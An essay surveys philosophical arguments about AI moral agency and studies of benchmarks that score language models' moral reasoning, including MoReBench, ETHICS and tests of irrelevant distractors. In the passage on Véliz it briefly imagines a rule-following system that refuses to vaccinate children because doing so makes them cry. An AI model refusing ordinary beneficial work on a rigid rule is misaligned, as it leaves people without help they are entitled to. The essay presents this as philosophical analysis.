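The racist is disturbing partly because he might stop following the rules when no officer is watching. Testers could try to address the same worry about a weapon's future conduct. If we knew that the racist would never break a rule, part of the objection to him would disappear, but perhaps not all of it, because the mother of a man he shot could still mind that he had enjoyed it. A weapon doesn't enjoy killing, so her complaint applies more clearly to the racist than to the weapon.

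Real soldiers also act from mixed motives such as fear and revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right one but might not. This seems reasonable if the main harm lies in acting from hatred or cruelty. It will not persuade someone who thinks that whoever kills a person owes them at least some consideration of the value of their life.

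### Decisions that belong to someone

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, starts with the case of Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment his father would probably live another ten years in worse health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam has to decide but doesn't know what to do, so he consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice on repairing his car. Sparrow argues that Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but that Adam's reasoning is a caricature of moral thought.

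Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that ethical problems belong to particular people. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can take over Adam's decision in the same way. If Adam later regrets it, his remorse will be about what he did, not what the app said. The café owner's question to his assistant involves both kinds of problem. Whether the takings will cover the rent is a question like Brian's, while whether he should risk his family's savings is more like Adam's.

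Sparrow also thinks the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss can be banal on a tea towel. In his view, a machine has no such experience behind its words, and no face or voice that could show whether it means them. He concludes that we can't distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies. He also argues that a machine can't make an ethical decision of its own, because guilt over a bad decision could not ruin its life and forgiveness could not transform it.

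In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) answers with a different version of the story. Adam is distressed and time is short. He knows his father better than anyone else does, and Hal, an AI system, has spent so long with Adam that it knows him better than anyone else and can predict most of his choices. Hal offers to help and Adam accepts, knowing that he will be responsible whatever Hal says. Gogoshin doesn't think we would criticise Adam for this. In any case, situations in which people don't know what to do are a small part of moral life. Most moral failures come from weakness, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, and it isn't obvious that machines are especially prone to those.

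Gogoshin concedes that Hal can at most find the decision that best fits Adam's own values. If Adam is selfish and wants the inheritance, a perfect prediction will be selfish too. A good adviser sometimes tells people what they have failed to consider, and Gogoshin accepts that this may require values the other person doesn't have. She doesn't think the adviser needs a life story, though, since someone might read a message on a tea towel, think it over and decide to live by it. That seems right about some advice, but it is little help to a bereaved man who wants to hear from somebody who has been through it.

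Gogoshin goes further in her reply about remorse than in her reply about advice. She argues that people usually need remorse to correct their behaviour and earn trust, but a machine might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, in some other way. She also answers the complaint that a machine's values come from its makers. People's values, she says, also come partly from outside, and someone raised to be honest can still be honest.

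### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must be sentient, or at least able to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. A moral zombie could do good and harm, for example by giving to charity or betraying its friends. But a hurricane can also do good and harm without being a moral agent, and Véliz denies that a zombie could be one. If a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, the zombie will move. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason she gave.

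In this account, feeling teaches us what it means to harm someone and makes us care. Véliz thinks that for a system that feels nothing, values are only items on a list, perhaps with a number for their importance. Such a system would follow stand-ins for moral reasons. If a programmer told it never to make people cry, for example, it would refuse to vaccinate children until somebody added an exception. This is a prediction about behaviour, so testers can check it by looking for cases that the exceptions don't cover.

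Other parts of Véliz's case describe the algorithms of 2021. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, and that one built to find customers for worthless colleges can't ask whether it is wrong to prey on the poor. Today a language model can raise that question, and may change its answer when a user gives it a reason. Véliz could reply that the user's reason is only another input, but her argument would then rest entirely on the absence of feeling rather than on anything the system fails to do.

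Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a robot that has every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. It acts intentionally, has moral concepts, and understands and responds to moral reasons. Semler argues that none of these requires experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport when she goes there, without feeling anything about it. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad, without knowing what pain feels like. Purves and his colleagues had argued that morality can't be reduced to rules a programmer could write down. Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

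Véliz thinks that sympathising with someone in pain requires some idea of what pain is like, but not experience of that particular kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can therefore sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler doubts that such limited experience is enough. A person with depression may reasonably object if a friend claims to understand it from having been sad. And many people think it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although none of them can imagine what an octopus feels.

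People who worry about the octopus learned what suffering is from their own lives, which weakens the example. Semler acknowledges that her claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. Psychopaths don't settle the question either. Véliz cites them as clever people who can't appreciate morality because they lack guilt and sympathy. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents, or that their poor self-control explains the problem. Since psychopaths are sentient, their case shows at most that being able to feel pain isn't enough to appreciate morality.

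Older theories disagree in a similar way. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move us to act morally without sentiments. Kant imagined a kind man who loses all sympathy for others through grief but still helps them because he ought to. Kant thought this was the first time the man's help had moral worth. The man could still suffer, but he did not help others out of feeling for them.

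### How far the comparison with people holds

When we judge people by their conduct, as defenders of behavioural tests point out we do, we rely on a good deal of background knowledge. If a neighbour burns her hand and cries out, we know that her nerves resemble ours, and that people cried out when they burned themselves long before they could read about it. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of pain and would produce a moving one whether or not it felt anything, so its words are poor evidence either way.

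Sparrow denies that we infer the neighbour's pain from evidence. He says we see it in her face and have no reason to doubt it, except in special settings such as a theatre. With a machine, he thinks, the doubt never goes away, however much output it produces. Véliz adds that our emotions involve our bodies, as when excitement makes the heart beat faster. These points matter to whether a system feels anything, but much less to whether it will notice that a customer is about to lose his savings, where the comparison with people is fairer. A hospital can check whether a new doctor and a new model each respond to a change in a patient's symptoms without settling what either feels.

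People also hold one another to account. By the time someone applies for a job in a bank, other people have spent decades praising her, blaming her and expecting her to make amends, and she has usually changed as a result. A reference from a former employer is useful partly because she had a reputation to lose. Training may have adjusted a model's behaviour thousands of times, but this doesn't hold the model to account, because it doesn't have to explain itself to the person it harmed or repair the damage.

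That difference may narrow. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* notes that a military robot able to tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, and argues that a useful one would need to recognise human blame and respond to it properly. Engineers could test for this by telling a system that it had misidentified a farmer as a fighter, then observing whether it became more careful about similar cases without becoming useless. A robot that passed would have something in common with a person who learns from criticism, but passing would not show that it felt guilty.

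Shared biology is also not a reliable guide to good character. The trickster who courted the widow had the same nervous system as an honest visitor. Our common biology supports assuming that he could feel for her, and our common history supports treating him as answerable when he turns out not to have cared, but she could not have learned from either whether he was honest.

### Reasons, feeling and standing

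A tester can check whether a system's decisions depend on reasons. Semler calls the relevant ability regulative control, which means that an agent would decide differently if it had different reasons. For example, a moral agent who is dividing money between two people may change the shares if she learns that one of them stole from the other. A tester can give a system that fact and see whether its decision changes, much as in the tests that Haas and colleagues propose. A tester can also check whether a system understands why something is so. Semler takes a list of the abilities that make up this understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following another person's explanation, giving one's own, drawing the right conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same for a similar case, and a tester can ask a system to do each of these.

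Whether a system feels concern is a separate question, and behavioural tests may never settle it. Véliz's zombie feels nothing but by definition passes every such test. Looking inside a system would help only if we knew which processes produce feelings, and there is no generally accepted theory of that. How much it matters whether a system feels concern depends on what people want from it. A borrower mainly wants the bank's model to take his repayments into account and ignore his accent. A dying woman who talks to an assistant at night may want someone to care about her, and even a perfect record of considerate replies would not show whether the assistant does.

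Responsibility depends partly on abilities that a tester can examine, such as understanding a complaint and responding to it, and partly on a status that other people grant. Parents start to blame a child a little before she fully deserves it, which is one way she learns to be responsible. Courts can fine a company even though it has no feelings. Stahl allowed that there might be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they were not moral agents. Véliz thinks this would be a serious mistake, because locking a robot in a cell would not punish anyone, and the people who designed and sold it could escape blame.

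The café owner who gave up a sound business on his assistant's advice has no recourse against the assistant, which has no money and no reputation that it minds losing, so he will complain to the company. A law could change this by requiring every assistant to carry insurance that customers could claim on. The assistant would then be answerable in one limited sense, although the way it works and its test results would be the same as before.

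## Can moral answers be scored when thoughtful people disagree?

To test whether an AI system responds to moral reasons, a tester has to score its answers, but thoughtful people disagree about many of the questions she might ask. Some critics think this makes such testing impossible, because there is nothing to score the answers against.

### The case against any benchmark for ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. Their argument depends on the idea of ground truth, meaning the answers that a benchmark treats as correct. One can set it out in six premises:

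1. A benchmark scores a system by comparing its answers with a ground truth.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs answers that really are morally correct, and its designers need some way of knowing them.
3. Such answers exist only if moral realism is true. This is the view that claims such as "murder is wrong" report facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions or customs.
4. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so designers can't take it for granted.
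5. Even if moral realism is true, a system in use may meet an unlimited variety of situations, and no dataset can represent them all.
6. In ethics, a mistake in a rare situation can do serious harm.

They conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics, whether or not there are moral facts.

Philosophers dispute moral realism. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, rather like booing, and so can't be true or false. Error theorists think it is meant to state a fact but is false, because there are no moral facts. They would have to mark as false every answer that condemns anything. But a disputed view may still be correct, so the first four premises show only that designers rely on an assumption they haven't defended. LaCroix and Luccioni accept this and don't claim that realism is false.

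LaCroix and Luccioni need premises 5 and 6 to reach "impossible", but those premises seem to count equally against driving tests. A driving examiner watches someone for perhaps forty minutes on a few local roads. She can't arrange for ice, a burst tyre or a child running out from behind a van, and a driver who handles any of these badly may kill somebody. Driving tests still keep some dangerous drivers off the road. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that no benchmark can guarantee that a system will act rightly whatever happens. But a tester who wants only evidence can accept both premises and still test the system, provided she has something to mark the answers against.

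### Forty million choices about car crashes

Public opinion is one possible standard. The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident, in which players choose the less bad of two outcomes. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on nearly 40 million data points from around the world. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The game also asked them to choose between fit and unfit people, and between people of higher and lower social status.

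Awad has said that the original purpose was only to describe what people prefer. But he and two co-authors also proposed a voting system that would use the data to make ethical decisions for machines. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. People's stated choices don't establish how a car ought to behave. If most players would rather save a doctor than a criminal, a car that ignored people's occupations would score lower, although many of us would think it had behaved better.

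LaCroix also thinks that dilemmas like these make bad test questions, because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Readers have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion, which makes it easier to see which features of a case affect their judgments.

Awad and his co-authors proposed voting for cases where nobody has principles that could serve as ground truth. This has some merit, because a vote may be a fair way to decide when people disagree. A town can vote on a bypass without assuming that the majority is always right. But the players of an online game are not an electorate, because they did not know they were voting and people with easy internet access had more say than people without it.

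Votes can also produce nonsense, as Snoswell and colleagues point out. Suppose three doctors rank three patients for one kidney:

- Dr Ames puts the child first, then the mother of three, then the man who has waited longest.
- Dr Bell puts the mother first, then the man, then the child.
- Dr Cole puts the man first, then the child, then the mother.

Two of the three doctors prefer the child to the mother, two prefer the mother to the man, and two prefer the man to the child. Each doctor has a consistent view, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A tester could use a different rule for combining the rankings, but different rules can give different winners, and she can't determine from the rankings which rule to use.

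Anti-realists, who reject moral realism, can defend the survey more boldly. If there are no moral facts, people's opinions can't be a poor substitute for them. A teacher can mark a spelling test because English speakers share a convention, even though no fact of nature determines how to spell "rhythm". Perhaps a tester can mark moral answers in the same way, in which case the third premise of the argument is false.

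As LaCroix and Luccioni argue about the Moral Machine, the score here measures how well a decision matches the opinions of a particular set of people. The tester has to say which people, just as a teacher marking a spelling test has to say whether "color" or "colour" is correct. LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers stop claiming a system is ethical and say instead that "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". A hospital might report, for example, that its assistant follows the hospital's written policy on pain relief when it advises nurses.

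Specifying whose values an assistant is measured against is useful because it makes the claim testable, but it also changes the question. LaCroix and Luccioni call values "unambiguously relative". That is true of which values a hospital holds, but a nurse who thinks the hospital's policy leaves dying patients in pain is objecting to the policy itself, whoever holds it. As Moore would have noticed, she can agree that the assistant follows the policy perfectly and still ask whether what it does is right.

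### Where the ETHICS benchmark gets its answers

Designers can avoid some of these disputes by setting questions that look easier than trolley problems. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, probably the most cited test of language models' ethical abilities. Its correct answers come from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Three of its categories are named after moral theories. In the utilitarian category, the model has to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. In the category for deontology, the family of theories centred on duties, it has to apply ordinary rules about obligations. In the virtue category, it has to identify character traits.

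Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabelled a random 100 items from each of these categories in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024). They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19 per cent of the utilitarian pairs. Another 17 per cent of those pairs, and 8 per cent of the deontology items, lacked the context needed to answer them. Eighteen per cent of the deontology items did not test ethics, because a model could answer them correctly by spotting a physical impossibility. In an invented example, a babysitter says he needn't make the children's supper because they are on the moon.

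If the philosophers' labels were all correct, a perfect model would score 81 per cent on the pairs. A model that scored 95 per cent would have to repeat at least 14 of the crowdworkers' 19 mistakes in every hundred pairs, so it would be less accurate despite its higher score. The sample is small, though, and the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent. The philosophers may not have been right either. Training in ethics may help someone decide whether an excuse is fair, but it doesn't make them an authority on whether a picnic is more pleasant than a concert.

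Their more serious complaint is that the categories don't separate the theories. Every plausible moral theory has room for rules and character traits. Rule utilitarians, for instance, tell people to follow the rules that lead to the best consequences. The theories differ in how they justify a rule, but the items test only whether the model can follow one. Many utilitarians also think things other than pleasure matter. Even if every label were correct, a high deontology score wouldn't show that a model reasons like Kant.

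### What people value and what follows from it

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as a better starting point than moral theory. Psychologists designed it to measure how much people care about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and checked it in many cultures. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of this kind also cause confusion, because researchers use them to support claims about moral reasoning. They distinguish two problems.

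In the moral value problem, the system has to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the proportion of a population π who would reach each judgement *j* on a moral question *q*. In the moral norm problem, the system has to answer a question using a given moral theory *T*, producing a judgement and a justification *r* that validly derives the judgement from *T* and the relevant features of the case.

Suppose a father leaves £90,000 to be divided fairly among three children. One cared for him for ten years, and another is poor. In an invented survey, 60 per cent of people would give each child the same, 30 per cent would give the carer more, and 10 per cent would give the poor child more. A model that reproduces these proportions has solved the value problem for this case, but it may be unable to explain why a principle of equal shares gives £30,000 each, or whether a principle of rewarding effort should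 count the ten years. Another model might argue well from each principle but be wrong about which is popular.

All the people in the survey care about fairness, so a questionnaire that measures how much they care would not predict how they divide the money. Kierans and colleagues call the confusion a failure of construct validity, since researchers describe the score as measuring something other than what it measures. They seem to be right, but their distinction doesn't remove the disagreement. It gives the tester a ground truth once she has chosen a theory, and people disagree about which theory to choose. Even followers of the same theory disagree about what it implies, as Kantians have for two centuries about whether one may lie to a murderer.

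### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

Two teachers who disagree about capital punishment can often agree on which of two essays about it is better. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, using 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59 per cent of them the model advises somebody, and in the rest it has to act itself. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. The 23,018 criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, reasons clearly, gives useful help and avoids harmful advice.

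Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A model earns points equal to the size of that weight when it meets a positive criterion or avoids what a negative one describes. Its score is the share of the available points it earns. Suppose a rubric for the café owner's question has four criteria: warning him that he could lose his savings (+3), asking whether he has other income (+2), suggesting a market stall first (+1) and advising him to hide the risk from his wife (−3). An answer that gives the warning, suggests the stall and doesn't recommend secrecy, but doesn't ask about other income, earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points out of 9, or 78 per cent. A blank page would earn 3 out of 9, but only about 10 per cent in the real benchmark, where negative criteria are rarer.

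To test whether the rubrics favour one side, the researchers asked one group of experts to write good analyses supporting an assigned conclusion on each of 30 dilemmas, and another group to argue for the opposite conclusion. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within what chance could produce. This suggests that one set of criteria can fairly score people who reach opposite verdicts. But with only 30 dilemmas, the comparison could easily have missed a bias of several points.

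On average, the models avoided harm about 81 per cent of the time but met only 48 per cent of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a blog post also called *MoReBench*, give the example of an AI chess tutor whose pupils depend on its suggestions and have a tournament soon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that the tutor might hinder learning but did not take this conflict into account in its answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini noted that fewer suggestions would help the pupils think for themselves but might leave them worse prepared, and proposed adjusting the help to each pupil. The gap between the two scores is real, but the harm score overstates how well the models did, since a model can avoid giving harmful advice by giving hardly any advice.

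The main results are based on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. For some models only a summary is available, and it may be tidier than the reasoning it describes. Length also matters a good deal, because a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because small models write out steps that larger ones leave implicit. The researchers therefore also report a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. A model that scores 70 with 2,000 characters then gets 35, and one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters gets 40. The largest model scored highest on this measure in most of the families. People can also disagree about whether brevity is a virtue in moral reasoning, and how much of one. Kierans and colleagues complain that the correction rewards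 models for hiding their reasoning.

They also object that a model can score points on a rubric by mentioning a consideration it never uses. This objection applies to a criterion such as "considers the pupils' independence", but it applies less to a criterion about how independence affects the final advice.

To mark so many answers, the researchers used another language model, GPT-oss-120b. It scored 76 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with a human expert. Two human experts agreed fairly well on whether an answer met a criterion (0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But agreement on how to apply the criteria doesn't show that two experts would have chosen the same ones. Of the people who wrote the criteria, 83 per cent came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

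### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might include, while the models had to write an analysis, and nobody puts every relevant point into one answer. So in June 2026 they gave models the philosophers' task. Each model wrote a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas, and GPT-oss-120b judged whether each human criterion expressed the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric. The table gives the weighted percentage of human criteria that each model captured, alongside its score for an ordinary open answer to the same dilemmas.

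| Model | Open answer | Human criteria captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The rubrics from the first three models, all made by leading developers, captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the human criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations.

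The bottom half of the table makes this harder to accept. LLaMA 3.2 3B captured 81.2 per cent with only about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a language model in 2026. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open answers scored 18 points lower. These close scores may reflect knowledge that all the models share, as Zhu and Lazar believe, but the measure may also be too easy to satisfy. If a model lists "considers everyone affected" as a feature of a good answer, a lenient judge could match that to dozens of more specific points.

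Some evidence suggests that leniency plays a part. Zhu and Lazar also compared the wording of the criteria numerically, and by that stricter method only 53.5 per cent of the human points had a close match in a model's rubric. This figure is probably too low, because two people can make the same point in very different words. The true share could lie anywhere between the two figures.

The philosophers' and models' rubrics each included points that the other's missed. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. The philosopher's rubric included the points that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the other band members might be blameless. GPT-5.4's rubric omitted both, but included a point the philosopher had missed, that the journalist was a lifelong fan and so might be biased.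 Across 100 dilemmas, the models had 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers. Many of the models' unique points were about good practice in general, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. Without the category of practical wisdom and framing, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count such advice as a moral consideration.

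Zhu and Lazar report no control for advice that would fit any dilemma, which could raise the capture score. A tester could check for this by comparing the philosopher's rubric for the journalist's dilemma with a model's rubric for an unrelated one, about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd in a college dormitory. If the judge still found 60 per cent of the philosopher's points in the unrelated rubric, most of a score of 89 would come from such general advice. If it found only 10 per cent, the models would have shown that they understand the journalist's case.

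Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria break the benchmark's own instructions, which say that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include rather than a single line of argument. One criterion requires an answer to say that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward, which many good answers would leave out. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and propose new wording for those that broke the rule, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposals. They changed 44 per cent of the criteria. Their version of the therapist criterion requires an answer to address the practical implications of declining medication, including for treatment options.

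After the rewrite, the average score of 13 models rose by 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3. Almost all of the rise came from the criteria that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had changed. Both were among the models scored, but the figures don't suggest that they made the test easier for themselves in particular. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3, while every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8.

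It is less clear that the new criteria are better. Zhu and Lazar checked their judgement with three language models, all of which rated the human criteria as less general than the model-written ones. But language models may rate model-written sentences more highly. The rule also pushes scores upwards. If every criterion describes something most good answers include, good answers will get high marks and the scores won't distinguish them from excellent ones. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. These similar scores may mean that both models answer well, but they may also mean that the criteria are too easy to meet.

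Zhu and Lazar show that the original scores are poor evidence that models reason badly, but for the same reason, the higher scores are not strong evidence that models reason well. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that listing considerations is a different ability from organising them into a sound argument, and that a rubric can't check whether the argument is valid.

### Marking for reasonableness

Snoswell and colleagues want testers to give up ground truth except in extreme cases. In their survey of 69 papers that test the moral abilities of language models, 75 per cent compared the model's judgements with some reference answer, and only 15 per cent asked whether its judgements were reasonable. They borrow an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens who disagree about how to live should still look for fair terms of cooperation. We don't expect a colleague to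 share our moral views, but we do expect her to be reasonable. They think this requires that she

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can give adequate reasons for them
- treats morally similar cases alike
- makes only reasonable mistakes.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant what to do about her mother, who has dementia and can no longer live alone. A panel of 20 people with different backgrounds reads four possible answers. Nineteen think it is reasonable to pay for help at home, 18 think it is reasonable to move the mother into a care home, and 15 think it is reasonable for the daughter to give up her job to care for her. None think it is reasonable to lock the mother in the house during the day. The assistant passes if it gives any of the first three answers. The tester doesn't need to know which of the three is best, so the panel doesn't have to agree on that.

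A single answer is not enough to satisfy the other requirements. If the assistant tells daughters to give up their jobs and sons to pay for help, the pattern is unreasonable even though each answer may be reasonable on its own. The tester can look for such patterns and check the assistant's stated reasons by changing one fact at a time, as with the flatmate's letters. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict. As for mistakes, an assistant might reasonably misjudge how quickly the illness will progress, but not whether a frightened woman would mind being locked in.

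This method answers much of LaCroix and Luccioni's argument. An emotivist or an error theorist could accept it, because its purpose is to help people who disagree live and work together, which doesn't require moral facts. Answers at the edge of the acceptable range are harder to score. The answer that the daughter may give up her job could pass if the tester requires three-quarters of the panel to approve, but fail if she requires four-fifths. A more serious problem is that a thoughtful minority may think the majority's range is itself wrong. A vegan who believes that killing animals for food is a grave wrong will not be satisfied by a panel that approves every lamb recipe. Calling her view unreasonable would require an argument beyond the panel's numbers.

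The method also loses some information, because two assistants that always stay within the range get the same mark even if one consistently gives wiser advice. This may not matter to a company that wants to avoid disasters, but it matters a good deal to a woman who has to decide about her mother by Friday.

### What more evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are empirical, but nobody has collected the data yet. Researchers could ask two philosophers to write rubrics for the same dilemma independently, then measure how much of each rubric the other covers. If the overlap were 85 per cent, a model's score of 89 would look like expert performance, and experts would agree more than the sceptics suppose. If it were 50 per cent, either the model's list would be unusually complete or the judge would be scoring too leniently, and the control with unrelated dilemmas could help show which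 explanation is right.

Researchers could also ask philosophers to write open answers under the same conditions as the models. Zhu and Lazar say that without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a human's. The scores for experts' analyses in *MoReBench* offer a hint, but the paper describes its scale ambiguously. *MoReBench* describes a score from 0 to 100, which would put the experts' 0.53 and 0.55 at 53 and 55, well below the leading models' open answers. But its printed formula runs from −1 to 1, which would mean the experts earned about 77 per cent of the weight, somewhat more than the models.

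Rubrics from philosophers in Nairobi, Cairo or Beijing would show how much the present criteria depend on where their writers live. If the new rubrics closely matched the present ones, there would be much less reason to worry about relying on Western experts. If they differed, the tester would know where, but not which rubric to use. Even a perfect survey of every adult alive wouldn't settle that, because it would measure what people think about looking after parents or eating lamb, not whether they are right. Three centuries ago, such a survey would have found many people who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Collecting more answers can't show whether there are moral facts or where reasonable disagreement ends.

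An evaluator may be able to compare two systems without knowing which moral theory is right. A smaller part of MoReBench has 150 cases in which the model must reason within one of five named theories. Models did better on average with Kantian and utilitarian reasoning (about 65 per cent each) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58 per cent) or with contractarianism (57 per cent), which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest in virtue ethics, contractarianism and contractualism, which asks what rules nobody could reasonably reject. An evaluator who can't decide among these three theories can still say which model applies them best, and has to choose a theory only where the rankings differ.

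## Do good results carry over to new wording, harder cases and action?

A score measures how a model answered a set of questions as they were worded. The café owner's assistant might call his plan poor on Monday but tell him on Tuesday to go ahead with it, after he opens his message with a complaint about the smell of the bins. The rent and takings haven't changed, so something other than the café's finances must have affected at least one of the answers, and Monday's good advice is weaker evidence of competence than it seemed. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant gave the same advice however he worded the question, and still gave it when he buried the important figures in ten pages of notes.

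People who disagree about tests will interpret Tuesday's answer differently. Someone who thinks passing a behavioural test is enough can say that the assistant failed on Tuesday, but must then say how many such cases a test should include. Someone who wants evidence of competence can count the size of the change as part of that evidence. Aristotle thought virtue required a firm and unchanging character, so honesty that depended on the bins would not qualify. A follower of Dancy might ask how the tester knows that the bins are irrelevant, since a bad smell could matter a lot to a café.

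### Finding what matters in a messy case

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. Six models and some members of the public did all five. Judges recruited online then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task. In the first experiment, 590 judges compared answers to 12 published cases. In the second, 586 judges compared answers to 12 new cases, which mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers.

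On the published cases, no model did reliably worse than the public at anything. The results for finding relevant features imply that GPT-4o would beat the human answer in about 58 of 100 comparisons, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 53. On the new cases, Claude would win about 41 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 45, while GPT-4o was no longer reliably ahead. This change is moderate, since even the worst model would still win about two comparisons in five, though the researchers call it a "striking reversal". The models struggled mostly with finding and weighing features. None of them differed reliably from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

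The new cases were messier than the published ones and less familiar, since the published cases may have been in the models' training data. Either difference could explain the drop. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding irrelevant details to published cases and removing them from new ones.

The philosophers did no better than the public at any of the tasks. Perhaps most people reason well about everyday problems, or perhaps the judges, who were also members of the public, didn't recognise better reasoning. Agreement among the judges was limited. On average, 73 per cent of those who compared the same two answers sided with the majority, but panels of that size would average over 60 per cent if everyone chose at random.

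### Unpleasant stories and loaded questions

Psychologists have reported that people help strangers more readily near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less readily near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested four models for a similar effect by putting a short story before each moral question. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). The questions included 687 fairly clear choices, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim, and 680 hard ones.

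Unpleasant stories, such as those involving a bad smell, generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. The biggest effect was on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. In the clear cases, its probability of choosing the right action fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so much of the fall probably came from having any story at all. Across the four models, the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral stories in these cases was still large, at over 10 points.

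The researchers also asked the models to judge other people. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B's probability of calling an everyday act wrong rose by more than 20 points. GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, mostly showed no reliable change in these judgements. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help and made two of them worse. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

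The written reasoning suggests that part of the effect may come from a model answering a different question from the one the tester meant to ask. After a story about an untidy roommate, Qwen3-4B considered that the user might be in a bad mood and therefore likely to behave badly. It was predicting what someone would do, and a bad mood is relevant to that. Misreading the question is still a fault in an adviser, but a clearer question might correct it.

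Some emotional details may be morally relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds vivid descriptions of the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve. If a model then becomes more likely to choose to break the rule, the cause may be the vivid wording or the information about how bad the suffering is.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing, known as omission bias.

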